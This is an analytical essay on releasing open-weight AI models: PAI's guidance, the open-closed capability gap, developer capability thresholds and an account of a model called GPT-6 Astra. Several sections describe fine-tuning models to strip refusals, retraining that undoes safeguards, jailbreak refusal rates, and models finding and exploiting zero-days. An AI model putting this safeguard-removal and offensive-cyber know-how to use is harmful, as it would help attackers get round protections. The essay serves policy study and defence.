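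PAI wants safety features in "model architectures, interfaces and integrations". Users can replace an interface, so only features in the model itself have a chance of lasting. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in other people's experiments, further training had consistently undone existing techniques within several hundred steps, where a step is one small update to the weights. PAI had therefore made a baseline practice of something that nobody knew how to do reliably. It added "if applicable" to the practice for Specialized models, but not for Advanced models. Depending on how strict the auditor was, an audit on this point could fail nearly every open provider or accept any feature that took some effort to remove.

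A licence gives the provider grounds to object to a harmful use but doesn't help it find out about that use. Public feedback helps only with problems that people are willing to discuss. A developer may well report that a model works badly in Welsh, but someone who uses the voice-cloning model from the earlier example to impersonate a customer's daughter won't report the fraud. The company would more likely hear about it from the police or a newspaper.

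The developer could then change the licence for future users and stop hosting the weights, which would at least make them harder to find. PAI acknowledges in a note that the original developers will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build with the weights.

Some smaller changes show that PAI considered what an open provider can do. Its recommendation to release regular security updates is on the Advanced and Restricted list but not the Open one, presumably because the provider can't make anyone install them. Environmental reporting covers only the model's development, since the provider can't measure the electricity that other people's copies use. But the recommendation that the provider keep watching a retired model to prevent leaks looks like a leftover from the Restricted list, since the model's weights have been public since its release.

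Almost everything useful on this list has to happen before release. But PAI leaves out its guideline on responsible iteration, mentioning only "staged rollout considerations" under risk management, so the provider of an Advanced model could publish the weights on the first day without a limited trial. Casper and colleagues treat staged deployment as one of five main kinds of technical safeguard for open models, because developers can look for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still have control. A trial matters more before an open release than before an API launch, because an API provider can still withdraw the model. Responsible iteration is therefore probably the best guideline for an open provider to adopt from the Frontier list.

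### The advice for Frontier models

A provider that selects Frontier and Open on the website gets two short paragraphs and no guidelines. Partnership on AI recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have established confidence in their risk management, because such models may have capabilities that nobody has tested enough in use. Open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated" as practices and norms mature.

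The guidance does not say how a developer would demonstrate that its safeguards work. It does not specify a test, the kind of attacker the safeguards should withstand, who would judge the result, or a minimum period of restricted access. The checklists PAI published in November 2024 do not address this either, because they cover three other combinations of model and release type.

The advice also has a logical problem. A provider that offers its model through an API for a year without a serious incident has good evidence that its filters, customer checks and monitoring work, but it loses all three when it publishes the weights. It will have learned a lot about what people want from the model and what the model can do, but very little about whether the safeguards inside the model would still work once other people have the weights. To find that out, the provider needs the kind of test that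 PAI includes on the Advanced and Open list but leaves out here.

Boucher tried this combination on the website and, on his blog, called the result a "slap on the wrist" that amounted to "don't do that". This is a little unfair, since PAI says "initially", which allows for open release later. But he is right that the result doesn't help anyone who has decided to go ahead. A company that publishes a Frontier model against PAI's advice still needs to test it, document it and handle reports of misuse, yet PAI gives it less guidance than it gives the provider of a music generator. Such a company would do best to follow the Advanced and Open list and add the Frontier guidelines on iteration and the pre-systems card.

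### How the advice can lapse

A model can stop counting as Frontier without changing, because the test mostly compares it with other models. The gap between open and closed models gives an idea of how soon this could happen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, UK AISI estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

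Suppose a company finishes a Frontier model in January and, as PAI advises, offers it only through an API. If the average holds, somebody else publishes the weights of an equally capable model in May. By then the leading closed models have improved, so when the company answers PAI's questions again, it finds that its model is no longer significantly better than the state of the art. Unless the model can act in the real world, it is now Advanced and the advice to wait no longer applies. The company can publish the weights even though nobody has demonstrated a safeguard in the meantime.

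One reasonable defence of letting the advice lapse is that publishing a model adds little danger once people can download an equally capable one. This defence requires the model that catches up to be open, but under PAI's questions a closed competitor is enough for the advice to lapse. Epoch AI's index of general capability illustrates the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 when it came out in August 2025, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 153. The open model Kimi K2.5 was still slightly behind in January 2026, at 148, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, reached 152 in April. These margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but taken at face value they suggest that GPT-5 stopped leading the field several months before people could download an equally capable model.

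A better rule would keep a model in the highest type it has reached until its provider shows that the safeguards last or that an equally capable model is already public.

### How large the gap is

UK AISI based its estimate on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically trained beginner to expert. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models of four months earlier. The second kind used longer tasks, such as a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

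UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and its simulated networks have no defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months.

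| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, December 2025 | External data | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of general capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap between open and closed models may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. UK AISI also warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. When UK AISI and its American counterpart tested the open model Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi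 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even if the gap is eight months rather than four, PAI's advice would still lapse in the same way, but later.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Seger and colleagues argued for caution in 2023, and O'Brien and colleagues cite them on the risks of models that other people can modify and use unmonitored. The argument for caution is much stronger because a provider can't take back weights it has published, though it can still publish weights it has held back too long. But waiting delays research that needs the weights, and it leaves control of the most capable models with the few companies that can build them.

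Kapoor and colleagues developed the opposing argument in 2024. It is based on *marginal risk*, which is how much more harm people could do with the open model than with the tools they already have. If a search engine or an existing model would help a criminal just as much, withholding the new model prevents very little harm.

*Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a blog post from late 2023, introduces a policy brief that makes a related case. It argues that people had overstated the evidence that open models increase biological and cyber risks, but accepts that these models had already caused harm through non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. It proposes addressing that harm at choke points after a model's release, such as model-sharing platforms. One platform had let users offer rewards for models that produced pornography of real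 people, and banning such offers would not affect other uses of open models. The post also warns that making developers liable for what others do with open models would amount to banning those models.

Partnership on AI took a similar view in April 2024, writing that research had not yet found that open models significantly increased safety risks compared with closed ones, though they might make abusive imagery easier to produce. It also noted that about two thirds of the 149 foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from a third in 2021. This is compatible with its caution about Frontier models, because evidence about existing models is a weak guide to the risks of one that is well ahead of them. But it makes the absence of any guidelines for releasing a Frontier model openly harder to defend.

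The evidence on cyber risk has changed a lot since 2023. Open models can now do work that UK AISI grades at expert level, at least some of the time. UK AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed models, while among open models it cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the attack. An open model can add to the risk even when a closed one is equally capable, because it costs less, refuses less and can run without anyone monitoring it.

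Another weakness of the argument from marginal risk is that each open release adds to what people already have, so the next provider compares its model with a higher baseline. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) relied heavily on marginal risk when they assessed gpt-oss for OpenAI. But they warned that a series of small steps could take open models to dangerous levels without any single release standing out, and concluded that providers should also consider absolute risk. PAI's Frontier test has the same weakness, because a provider that is never far ahead of the others is never advised to wait.

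### Testing the worst case

Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing power and could train the model further, but could not build one like it from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first trained the model to stop refusing requests. It then complied with nearly every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

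They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" capability threshold in its developer framework. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1, an open model, with web access. The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

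OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

OpenAI's researchers had removed the model's safeguards and shown that it was still below the High threshold. They had not shown that the safeguards would last. Being below the threshold is a good reason to release a model, but PAI's Frontier advice doesn't mention it, and it stops applying as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

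The study's main weakness is that the company that wanted to release the model also designed the tests and judged the results. The researchers acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and small training sets, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also acknowledge that they did not give the competing open models the same training, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

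### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous things in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A program flagged documents that contained suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

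The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the harder of two tests of threat-related knowledge, and they showed no loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with other safeguards.

This is much closer to a lasting safeguard than anything available when PAI wrote its list. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed. The models were also far smaller than the leading open ones, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

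A filtered model can still use dangerous information it receives, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, but none of their defences withstood retraining combined with supplied information. They point out that someone who can already find the information may not gain much from the model.

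OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering the training data for gpt-oss, which cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no substantial difference in biology. The most likely explanation is that half of a very large dataset is still enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien's team removed almost everything relevant. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, suggest that results depend on the details of the filter. They add that results are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

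Their review of the research suggests that filtering works best on a whole scientific field. It works poorly on general tendencies, such as toxic language, and on some niche topics. In cyber security, where open models most clearly threaten to catch up, nobody yet knows whether a filter could remove knowledge of attacks without also removing knowledge that defenders need.

Casper and colleagues also hold that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. If they are right, a provider can show only that its safeguards withstand an attacker with a stated budget and level of skill. A Frontier provider that wanted to satisfy PAI could describe that attacker in advance, have outsiders carry out the attack, and publish how much effort it took to break the safeguards. PAI would still need to say how much effort is enough for a model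 that could help someone make a biological weapon.

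## Dividing duties among those who adapt, host and build on an open model

Further training can undo an open model's safeguards, so its safety depends heavily on what other people do with it after release. The 2023 guidelines from Partnership on AI (PAI) covered only providers. After public comments on them, PAI argued in April 2024 that responsibility must be spread across the value chain, because each kind of organisation in it has some access to the technology and some control over it.

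### The workshop

On 11 April 2024, PAI and GitHub, a platform where developers share code, brought together 50 experts from companies, universities and civil society. They discussed how to reduce the harm from open models without making them less accessible, and which organisations could best carry out each measure. The first question presupposes open release, so the answers are of little use in deciding whether a provider should publish a particular model.

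GitHub had an interest in the outcome because any duties for hosts would apply to it. It held about 1.6 million repositories of AI-related code and models at the time, according to its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*. Two weeks before the workshop, GitHub (2024) had told the US government that the evidence did not justify restricting open release. But it also argued that a model becomes widely available only when people can find it, which depends largely on online platforms. This dependence on platforms is a good reason to give hosts some responsibility.

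PAI published the results in July. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang thank 28 people by name in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. Four worked at GitHub, and none worked at Hugging Face or Civitai, the other two hosts in the report's diagram.

### The actors

| Actor | What it does | Examples in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and cloud providers | Supply computing power | Nvidia, Google Cloud |
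| Data providers | Supply datasets | Common Crawl, LAION |
| Model providers | Train models and distribute the weights | Meta (Llama 3), Mistral |
| Model adapters | Fine-tune models or make them run on other hardware | Meditron, Vicuna |
| Hosts | Make models available to developers | Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai |
| Application developers | Build models into products and services | Midjourney |
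| Distribution platforms | Carry applications and AI-generated content | Facebook, Apple App Store |
| Users | Use the products | Chatbot users, finance companies |
| Evaluation and operations providers | Test and help manage models at any stage | METR, MLCommons |

A company can have several of these roles. Meta trains Llama, offers its own chatbot and owns Facebook.

Srikumar and colleagues use non-consensual intimate imagery to show why the roles matter. A provider can screen its training data for harmful content, and both providers and adapters can add filters. If someone still produces a model tailored to such images, a host can remove it. Application developers can detect the images and let users report them, and social media platforms can limit their spread. But the scheme assigns duties only to providers, adapters, hosts and application developers, not to social media platforms.

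### Primary and secondary actors

Each of the report's 15 measures has at least one primary actor. Seven also have a secondary actor, which "should consider, adapt, or support" the measure.

| Measure | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevent** | | |
| Source and filter training data | Providers | Adapters |
| Evaluate safety and misuse | Providers | Adapters, application developers |
| Disclose AI-generated content | Providers, application developers | |
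| Give guidance and tools to later developers | Providers | Adapters |
| Publish a restrictive licence | Providers | |
| Moderate hosted models | Hosts | |
| Add safety measures for a particular use | Adapters, application developers | |
| Release in stages | Providers | |
| Build lasting safeguards into the model | Providers | Adapters |
| Add digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Providers | |
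| **Detect** | | |
| Monitor misuse and feedback | Providers, application developers | Adapters, hosts |
| Open channels for incident reports | Providers, hosts, application developers | Adapters |
| **Respond** | | |
| Act against policy violations | Hosts, application developers | |
| Plan for incidents and decommissioning | Providers, hosts | Adapters |
| Develop transparency reporting | Providers, hosts, application developers | |

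Providers are still the primary actors for 12 of the 15 measures. Adapters are primary actors for just one, which they share with application developers, although they can change a model's behaviour more than a host can. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that changes to a base model could introduce new risks, and suggest that adapters may need closer attention from policymakers as this part of the industry matures.

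### Preventing harm

Only the provider can filter the original training data. To keep out child sexual abuse material, it can compare files with databases of known images. It can also keep images of children separate from adult sexual content, so the model is less likely to learn to combine them. Srikumar and colleagues warn that filtering a very large dataset takes considerable money and expertise, and that attackers may deliberately plant harmful data. Providers also have to remove harmful material without making the data less representative.

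The report's evaluation methods include fine-tuning a model to behave as badly as possible, which is close to what OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. The report also repeats a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard than proprietary ones because providers can do less once an open model is released, but it does not specify how much higher. Tests are expensive and can't anticipate every misuse, and giving outside testers access may create new risks.

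Marking AI-generated content is harder with open models. One method is a *watermark*, a hidden signal that software can detect. In 2024, several techniques looked promising for images, audio and video, but there was no robust method for text from any model, open or closed. Nobody could build a watermark into a language model's weights, so software had to add it as the model generated text, and anyone running an open model could skip that step. Application developers can show a visible notice instead, but people who use cloned voices for fraud won't include one.

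Providers can also publish guidance for later developers, along with tools such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that helps applications filter risky output, but they can't make anyone use them. Guidance is most useful against what the report calls *reckless use*, which results from carelessness or ignorance, as opposed to deliberate *misuse*. A developer who learns that nobody has tested a model on children's medicine may decide not to use it for that, but publishing a model's weaknesses may also help criminals exploit them.

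Restrictive licences have a similar problem, since usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce them, and somebody has to pay for the legal work. Their terms can also be vague or conflict with one another. Open-source licences, as GitHub describes them, let anyone use a model for any purpose, so a ban on harmful applications breaks with that tradition. Srikumar and colleagues worry that such bans could push developers towards less restricted models and reduce investment in the safest ones. Less than a year after PAI made a restrictive licence a baseline practice, its staff warned that licences may have little practical effect.

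The report suggests that hosts list the licences whose terms are clear enough that they are willing to enforce them. A provider could then ask the host to remove a model uploaded in breach of its licence, which would probably be quicker than suing the uploader. Hosts can also take reports of abuse and check whether a model has adequate documentation. But moderation depends on user accounts, so it works better against people who upload models than against those who download them.

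More strictly, hosts could review a model's documentation before publishing the model. Developers often upload many versions in quick succession, and some projects are public from the first idea, so reviews could be a serious obstacle. Srikumar and colleagues add that reviewing uploads might turn a host from a neutral platform into a publisher. They suggest reviews only for models "meeting specific criteria" but don't give the criteria, so a host could review nothing and say that no model has met them.

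The report also notes that measures for detecting harm depend on where a model runs. Hosts that run models on their own servers can monitor use directly, while hosts that only offer downloads have to rely on reports of abuse.

### The November 2024 checklist

Partnership on AI used these 15 shared measures, almost unchanged, as its November 2024 checklist for Advanced models on Open release. The website still had the 19 guidelines for providers in July 2026, so two quite different lists cover the same combination of model and release type.

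The checklist has several new measures, including moderation by hosts, staged release and action against policy violations. But seven of the website's guidelines have no real counterpart in it:

- scanning for novel risks;
- security;
- risk management structures;
- the "key ingredient list";
- responsible sourcing of labour;
- human rights due diligence;
- environmental impacts.

Some of these omissions may just reflect the workshop's focus on misuse. But an open provider that reads only the checklist won't see any mention of a living wage for data workers.

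The checklist also has no baseline or recommended practices. Much of it describes what an actor "can" or "could" do, so the minimum is hard to determine. On incident reporting, PAI added possible whistleblower protection but left out the website's baseline practice of notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents.

The editing also looks hasty in places. Hosts are listed as both primary and secondary actors for incident reporting. They are no longer listed for monitoring, although the text under that heading still includes instructions for them to monitor. A provider would do best to keep following the website's 19 guidelines and use the checklist to work out what it needs from other organisations.

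### Example: a medical model built on Llama

Meditron, one of the adapters in the diagram, is a version of Llama fine-tuned for medicine. Suppose its developers post the weights on Hugging Face, and a software company builds the model into an application that suggests drug doses to doctors.

| Organisation | What it should do under the scheme |
|---|---|
| Meta (provider) | Filter Llama's training data, test the model and its safeguards, and document its limits |
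| Meditron's developers (adapter) | Add safeguards for medical use, support further evaluation and pass on guidance |
| Hugging Face (host) | Check the documentation, take incident reports and set criteria for removing the model |
| The software company (application developer) | Filter unsafe answers, tell doctors that the advice comes from AI, and monitor how they use it |

Suppose the fine-tuned model recommends dangerously high doses for children. Meta is the primary actor for evaluation, but it tested Llama before the medical version existed. Meditron's developers and the software company are only secondary actors. The developers might reasonably see their model as research and leave testing to whoever builds a product with it, while the company might assume that a model published for medical use has already had medical tests. All three could have followed the scheme without anyone testing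 children's doses.

The company has a primary duty to add safety measures for its particular use, and the report's examples include continuing evaluation. But that evaluation is meant to keep the adapted model "safe and unbiased", which could mean a general check on its answers. A clearer rule would give whoever last changed the weights the primary duty to evaluate the result, and make the application developer responsible for testing the finished product. Hugging Face could help by requiring each model's page to list who tested that version and for what.

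There may also be nobody responsible for correcting the fault. Meditron's developers might fix the model and upload a new version, but the software company could keep using its old copy without knowing about the problem. PAI says all actors should share information about issues they identify, but nobody has a specific duty to keep a list of downstream developers or warn them. Srikumar and colleagues cite research showing that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" of a complex value chain.

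### The EU rule on modified models

In guidelines on the AI Act published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) took the view that someone who adapts a model assumes a provider's legal duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

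Adapters may not know how much compute the original model took to train. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and does not pose systemic risk. The threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for an adapter that knows this, but about 60 times lower for one that can neither find nor estimate the figure. Adapters therefore have a good reason to want the provider's training compute published, as PAI suggests in its "key ingredient list".

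An adapter that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data, and its copyright duties are limited in the same way. But if the original model has systemic risk, the adapter also has to notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

Compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model, because someone could remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than the threshold of a third of that used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models. For a model trained on 3 trillion tokens, reaching the threshold would take further training on roughly a trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many.

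The European Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increases systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third of the original compute, which makes the threshold sound decisive. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the test in 2025, but thought the number might grow.

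In the medical example, the rule probably wouldn't give Meditron's developers a provider's duties, because fine-tuning usually takes far less than a third of the original compute. Hugging Face wouldn't become the provider either, since the Commission assigns that role to whoever develops and uploads a model. The software company could have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, and those duties might require the tests that PAI's scheme leaves uncertain. PAI's guidance covers every adapter, but PAI can't enforce it.

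### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. The deal joins a supplier of computing hardware with a company that hosts models. PAI's diagram already gives Hugging Face two roles, as a host and, because of its leaderboard of open models, as an evaluation provider.

PAI had expected changes of this kind. *From Code to Consumer*, a post that accompanied its July 2024 report, called PAI's map of the value chain a baseline for anticipating later shifts. Srikumar and colleagues also noted that when one company takes on several roles, accountability may become simpler, but outsiders may see less and control may become more centralised.

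The scheme can accommodate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face because duties depend on what an organisation does, regardless of who owns it. Hugging Face would still have to moderate models, and Nvidia would gain those duties through its new subsidiary. But the scheme has no rule for conflicts of interest. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run models, so it may lose business if Hugging Face removes a popular one. Hugging Face might also have to judge the documentation of a model published by Nvidia, or rank that model against competitors' models.

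An independent reviewer for Nvidia's models would address part of this problem. Hugging Face could also publish its moderation decisions, including how long it took to act on each complaint, so that outsiders could compare how it treats Nvidia's models with how it treats everyone else's.

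## Deciding when a model is too dangerous to release

A model's provider decides whether to release it, and hosts, adapters and application developers can limit its harm only after that. In guideline 5, Partnership on AI (PAI) says providers should have a policy that defines when to hold a model back. PAI considers this a baseline practice even for an openly released Specialized model, such as a music generator, but doesn't suggest what the policy might be.

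Several AI companies have published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, usually based on capability thresholds. The company announces in advance that it will add safeguards, delay the release or stop development if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, unlike a compute threshold.

### How a capability threshold works

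OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity threshold is the most useful example because a model has since crossed its upper level.

OpenAI starts by describing a threat. It tracks only threats of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The path from the model to the harm must be plausible, and the ability involved must be measurable. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. In cyber security, OpenAI's worst case is a single person or group using a model to break into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

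It then names the abilities that would make the threat real. Some of them involve a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

| Level | Ability (either one is enough) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
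| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

OpenAI then decides what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability level, and runs automated evaluations. If it needs more evidence, it can add red teaming by experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find ways to make it do more.

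The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, uses all the evidence, not just a score, to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Read literally, the halt at the Critical level would last only until OpenAI specified a Critical standard, although another rule requires sufficient safeguards during the development of any Critical model. OpenAI had not specified the standard as of April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

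### Which came first

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, according to the company's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government. PAI released its guidance five weeks later, after this first developer framework but before the others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December, Google DeepMind's framework followed in May 2024, and Meta's in February 2025.

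Anthropic based its policy on AI Safety Levels, which it adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level is a set of safeguards for models with certain abilities. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the comparison was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. It therefore left the later levels largely undefined.

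Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months. Footnotes to OpenAI's 2025 framework provide some support for influence between the companies. OpenAI notes there that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its conditions for tracking a threat.

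PAI's known connection to these frameworks is weaker. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were in its working group, so they knew the text well and could have taken ideas from it to their companies. They could equally have brought ideas from their companies to the group, since Anthropic's policy was already public when PAI released the guidance. Crediting PAI with part of a company's framework would require stronger evidence, such as a footnote like OpenAI's or a draft that shows where an idea came from.

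At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risks. The companies listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include every company from PAI's working group except Apple. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, explaining when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds.

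That promise went further than anything in the guidance, because it specified a consequence. But each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks of this kind by March 2026. If that count is complete, at least four of the original 16 signatories still had none a year after the deadline.

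### The two approaches compared

| | PAI's guidance | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | The combination of model type and release type | A model's reaching, or seeming likely to reach, a named level of dangerous ability |
| Who decides | The provider, which chooses its own internal structure | Senior management, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a board committee |
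| What must follow | Up to 22 guidelines, most with baseline practices | Safeguards against the particular threat, with evidence that they work |
| What happens if safeguards are missing | Whatever the provider's own policy requires | No deployment at High; a halt to development at Critical |
| Which harms count | A broad range, including bias, labour, human rights and the environment | Severe harm from biological or chemical weapons, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement |
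| What part release type plays | It determines which list applies | It affects the tests and safeguards, but a Critical model needs safeguards even without a release |

PAI's 2023 guidance already includes several elements of the later frameworks. It asks more of providers with more capable models, and it tells Frontier providers to test for "dangerous capabilities", try a limited release first and decide when not to release. But it doesn't tie particular test results to particular responses. If an evaluation shows that a model can shut down a hospital's network, the guidance tells the provider to address the risk and adapt its plans, which the provider could do by cancelling the release or by adding a filter. With a capability threshold, the provider would have chosen its response before it knew the result, when it had less reason to choose a convenient one.

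A provider can close this gap while still following the guidance. Its policy under guideline 5 could name the dangerous abilities, the tests and the results that would stop a release, although PAI does not ask for this.

Developer frameworks have a different gap. OpenAI's conditions exclude most of the harms in PAI's societal guidelines. Mass unemployment could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably build up over years and governments could respond, so it would not meet the condition that harm be immediate or beyond repair. Low pay for data workers would fall far short of the required severity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers only catastrophic risks.

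Both companies point out that they deal with lesser harms in other policies. That is a fair defence of a narrow framework, since a list that covered everything might distract from the few dangers that could kill thousands of people. But those policies need not affect whether a model is released. PAI lists human rights assessments alongside red teaming, which at least suggests that the people deciding on a release should see both.

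Whether a model is judged too dangerous to release depends on which harms the developer chooses to track, as the treatment of persuasion shows. Persuasion is PAI's only example of a dangerous capability. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for it, but OpenAI dropped the category in the 2025 version because persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it handles the problem through its usage rules and by monitoring its products. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds this unconvincing. He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society as a whole, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it.

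The companies also set different thresholds. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's highest cyber threshold without crossing any of Anthropic's. PAI at least asks every provider whether its model could help with a cyber attack, though one "yes" only makes the model Advanced.

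### GPT-6 Astra under both approaches

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that after a few days of testing Astra, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring its reasoning in training and evaluation. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

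On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

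Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit zero-days. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the "many" in OpenAI's threshold, since the post describes attacks on only a few pieces of software. OpenAI had to judge whether the results would extend to other systems, and it chose the more cautious answer.

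OpenAI released Astra two days later. It gave the advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, it relied on several layers of protection. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring had to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

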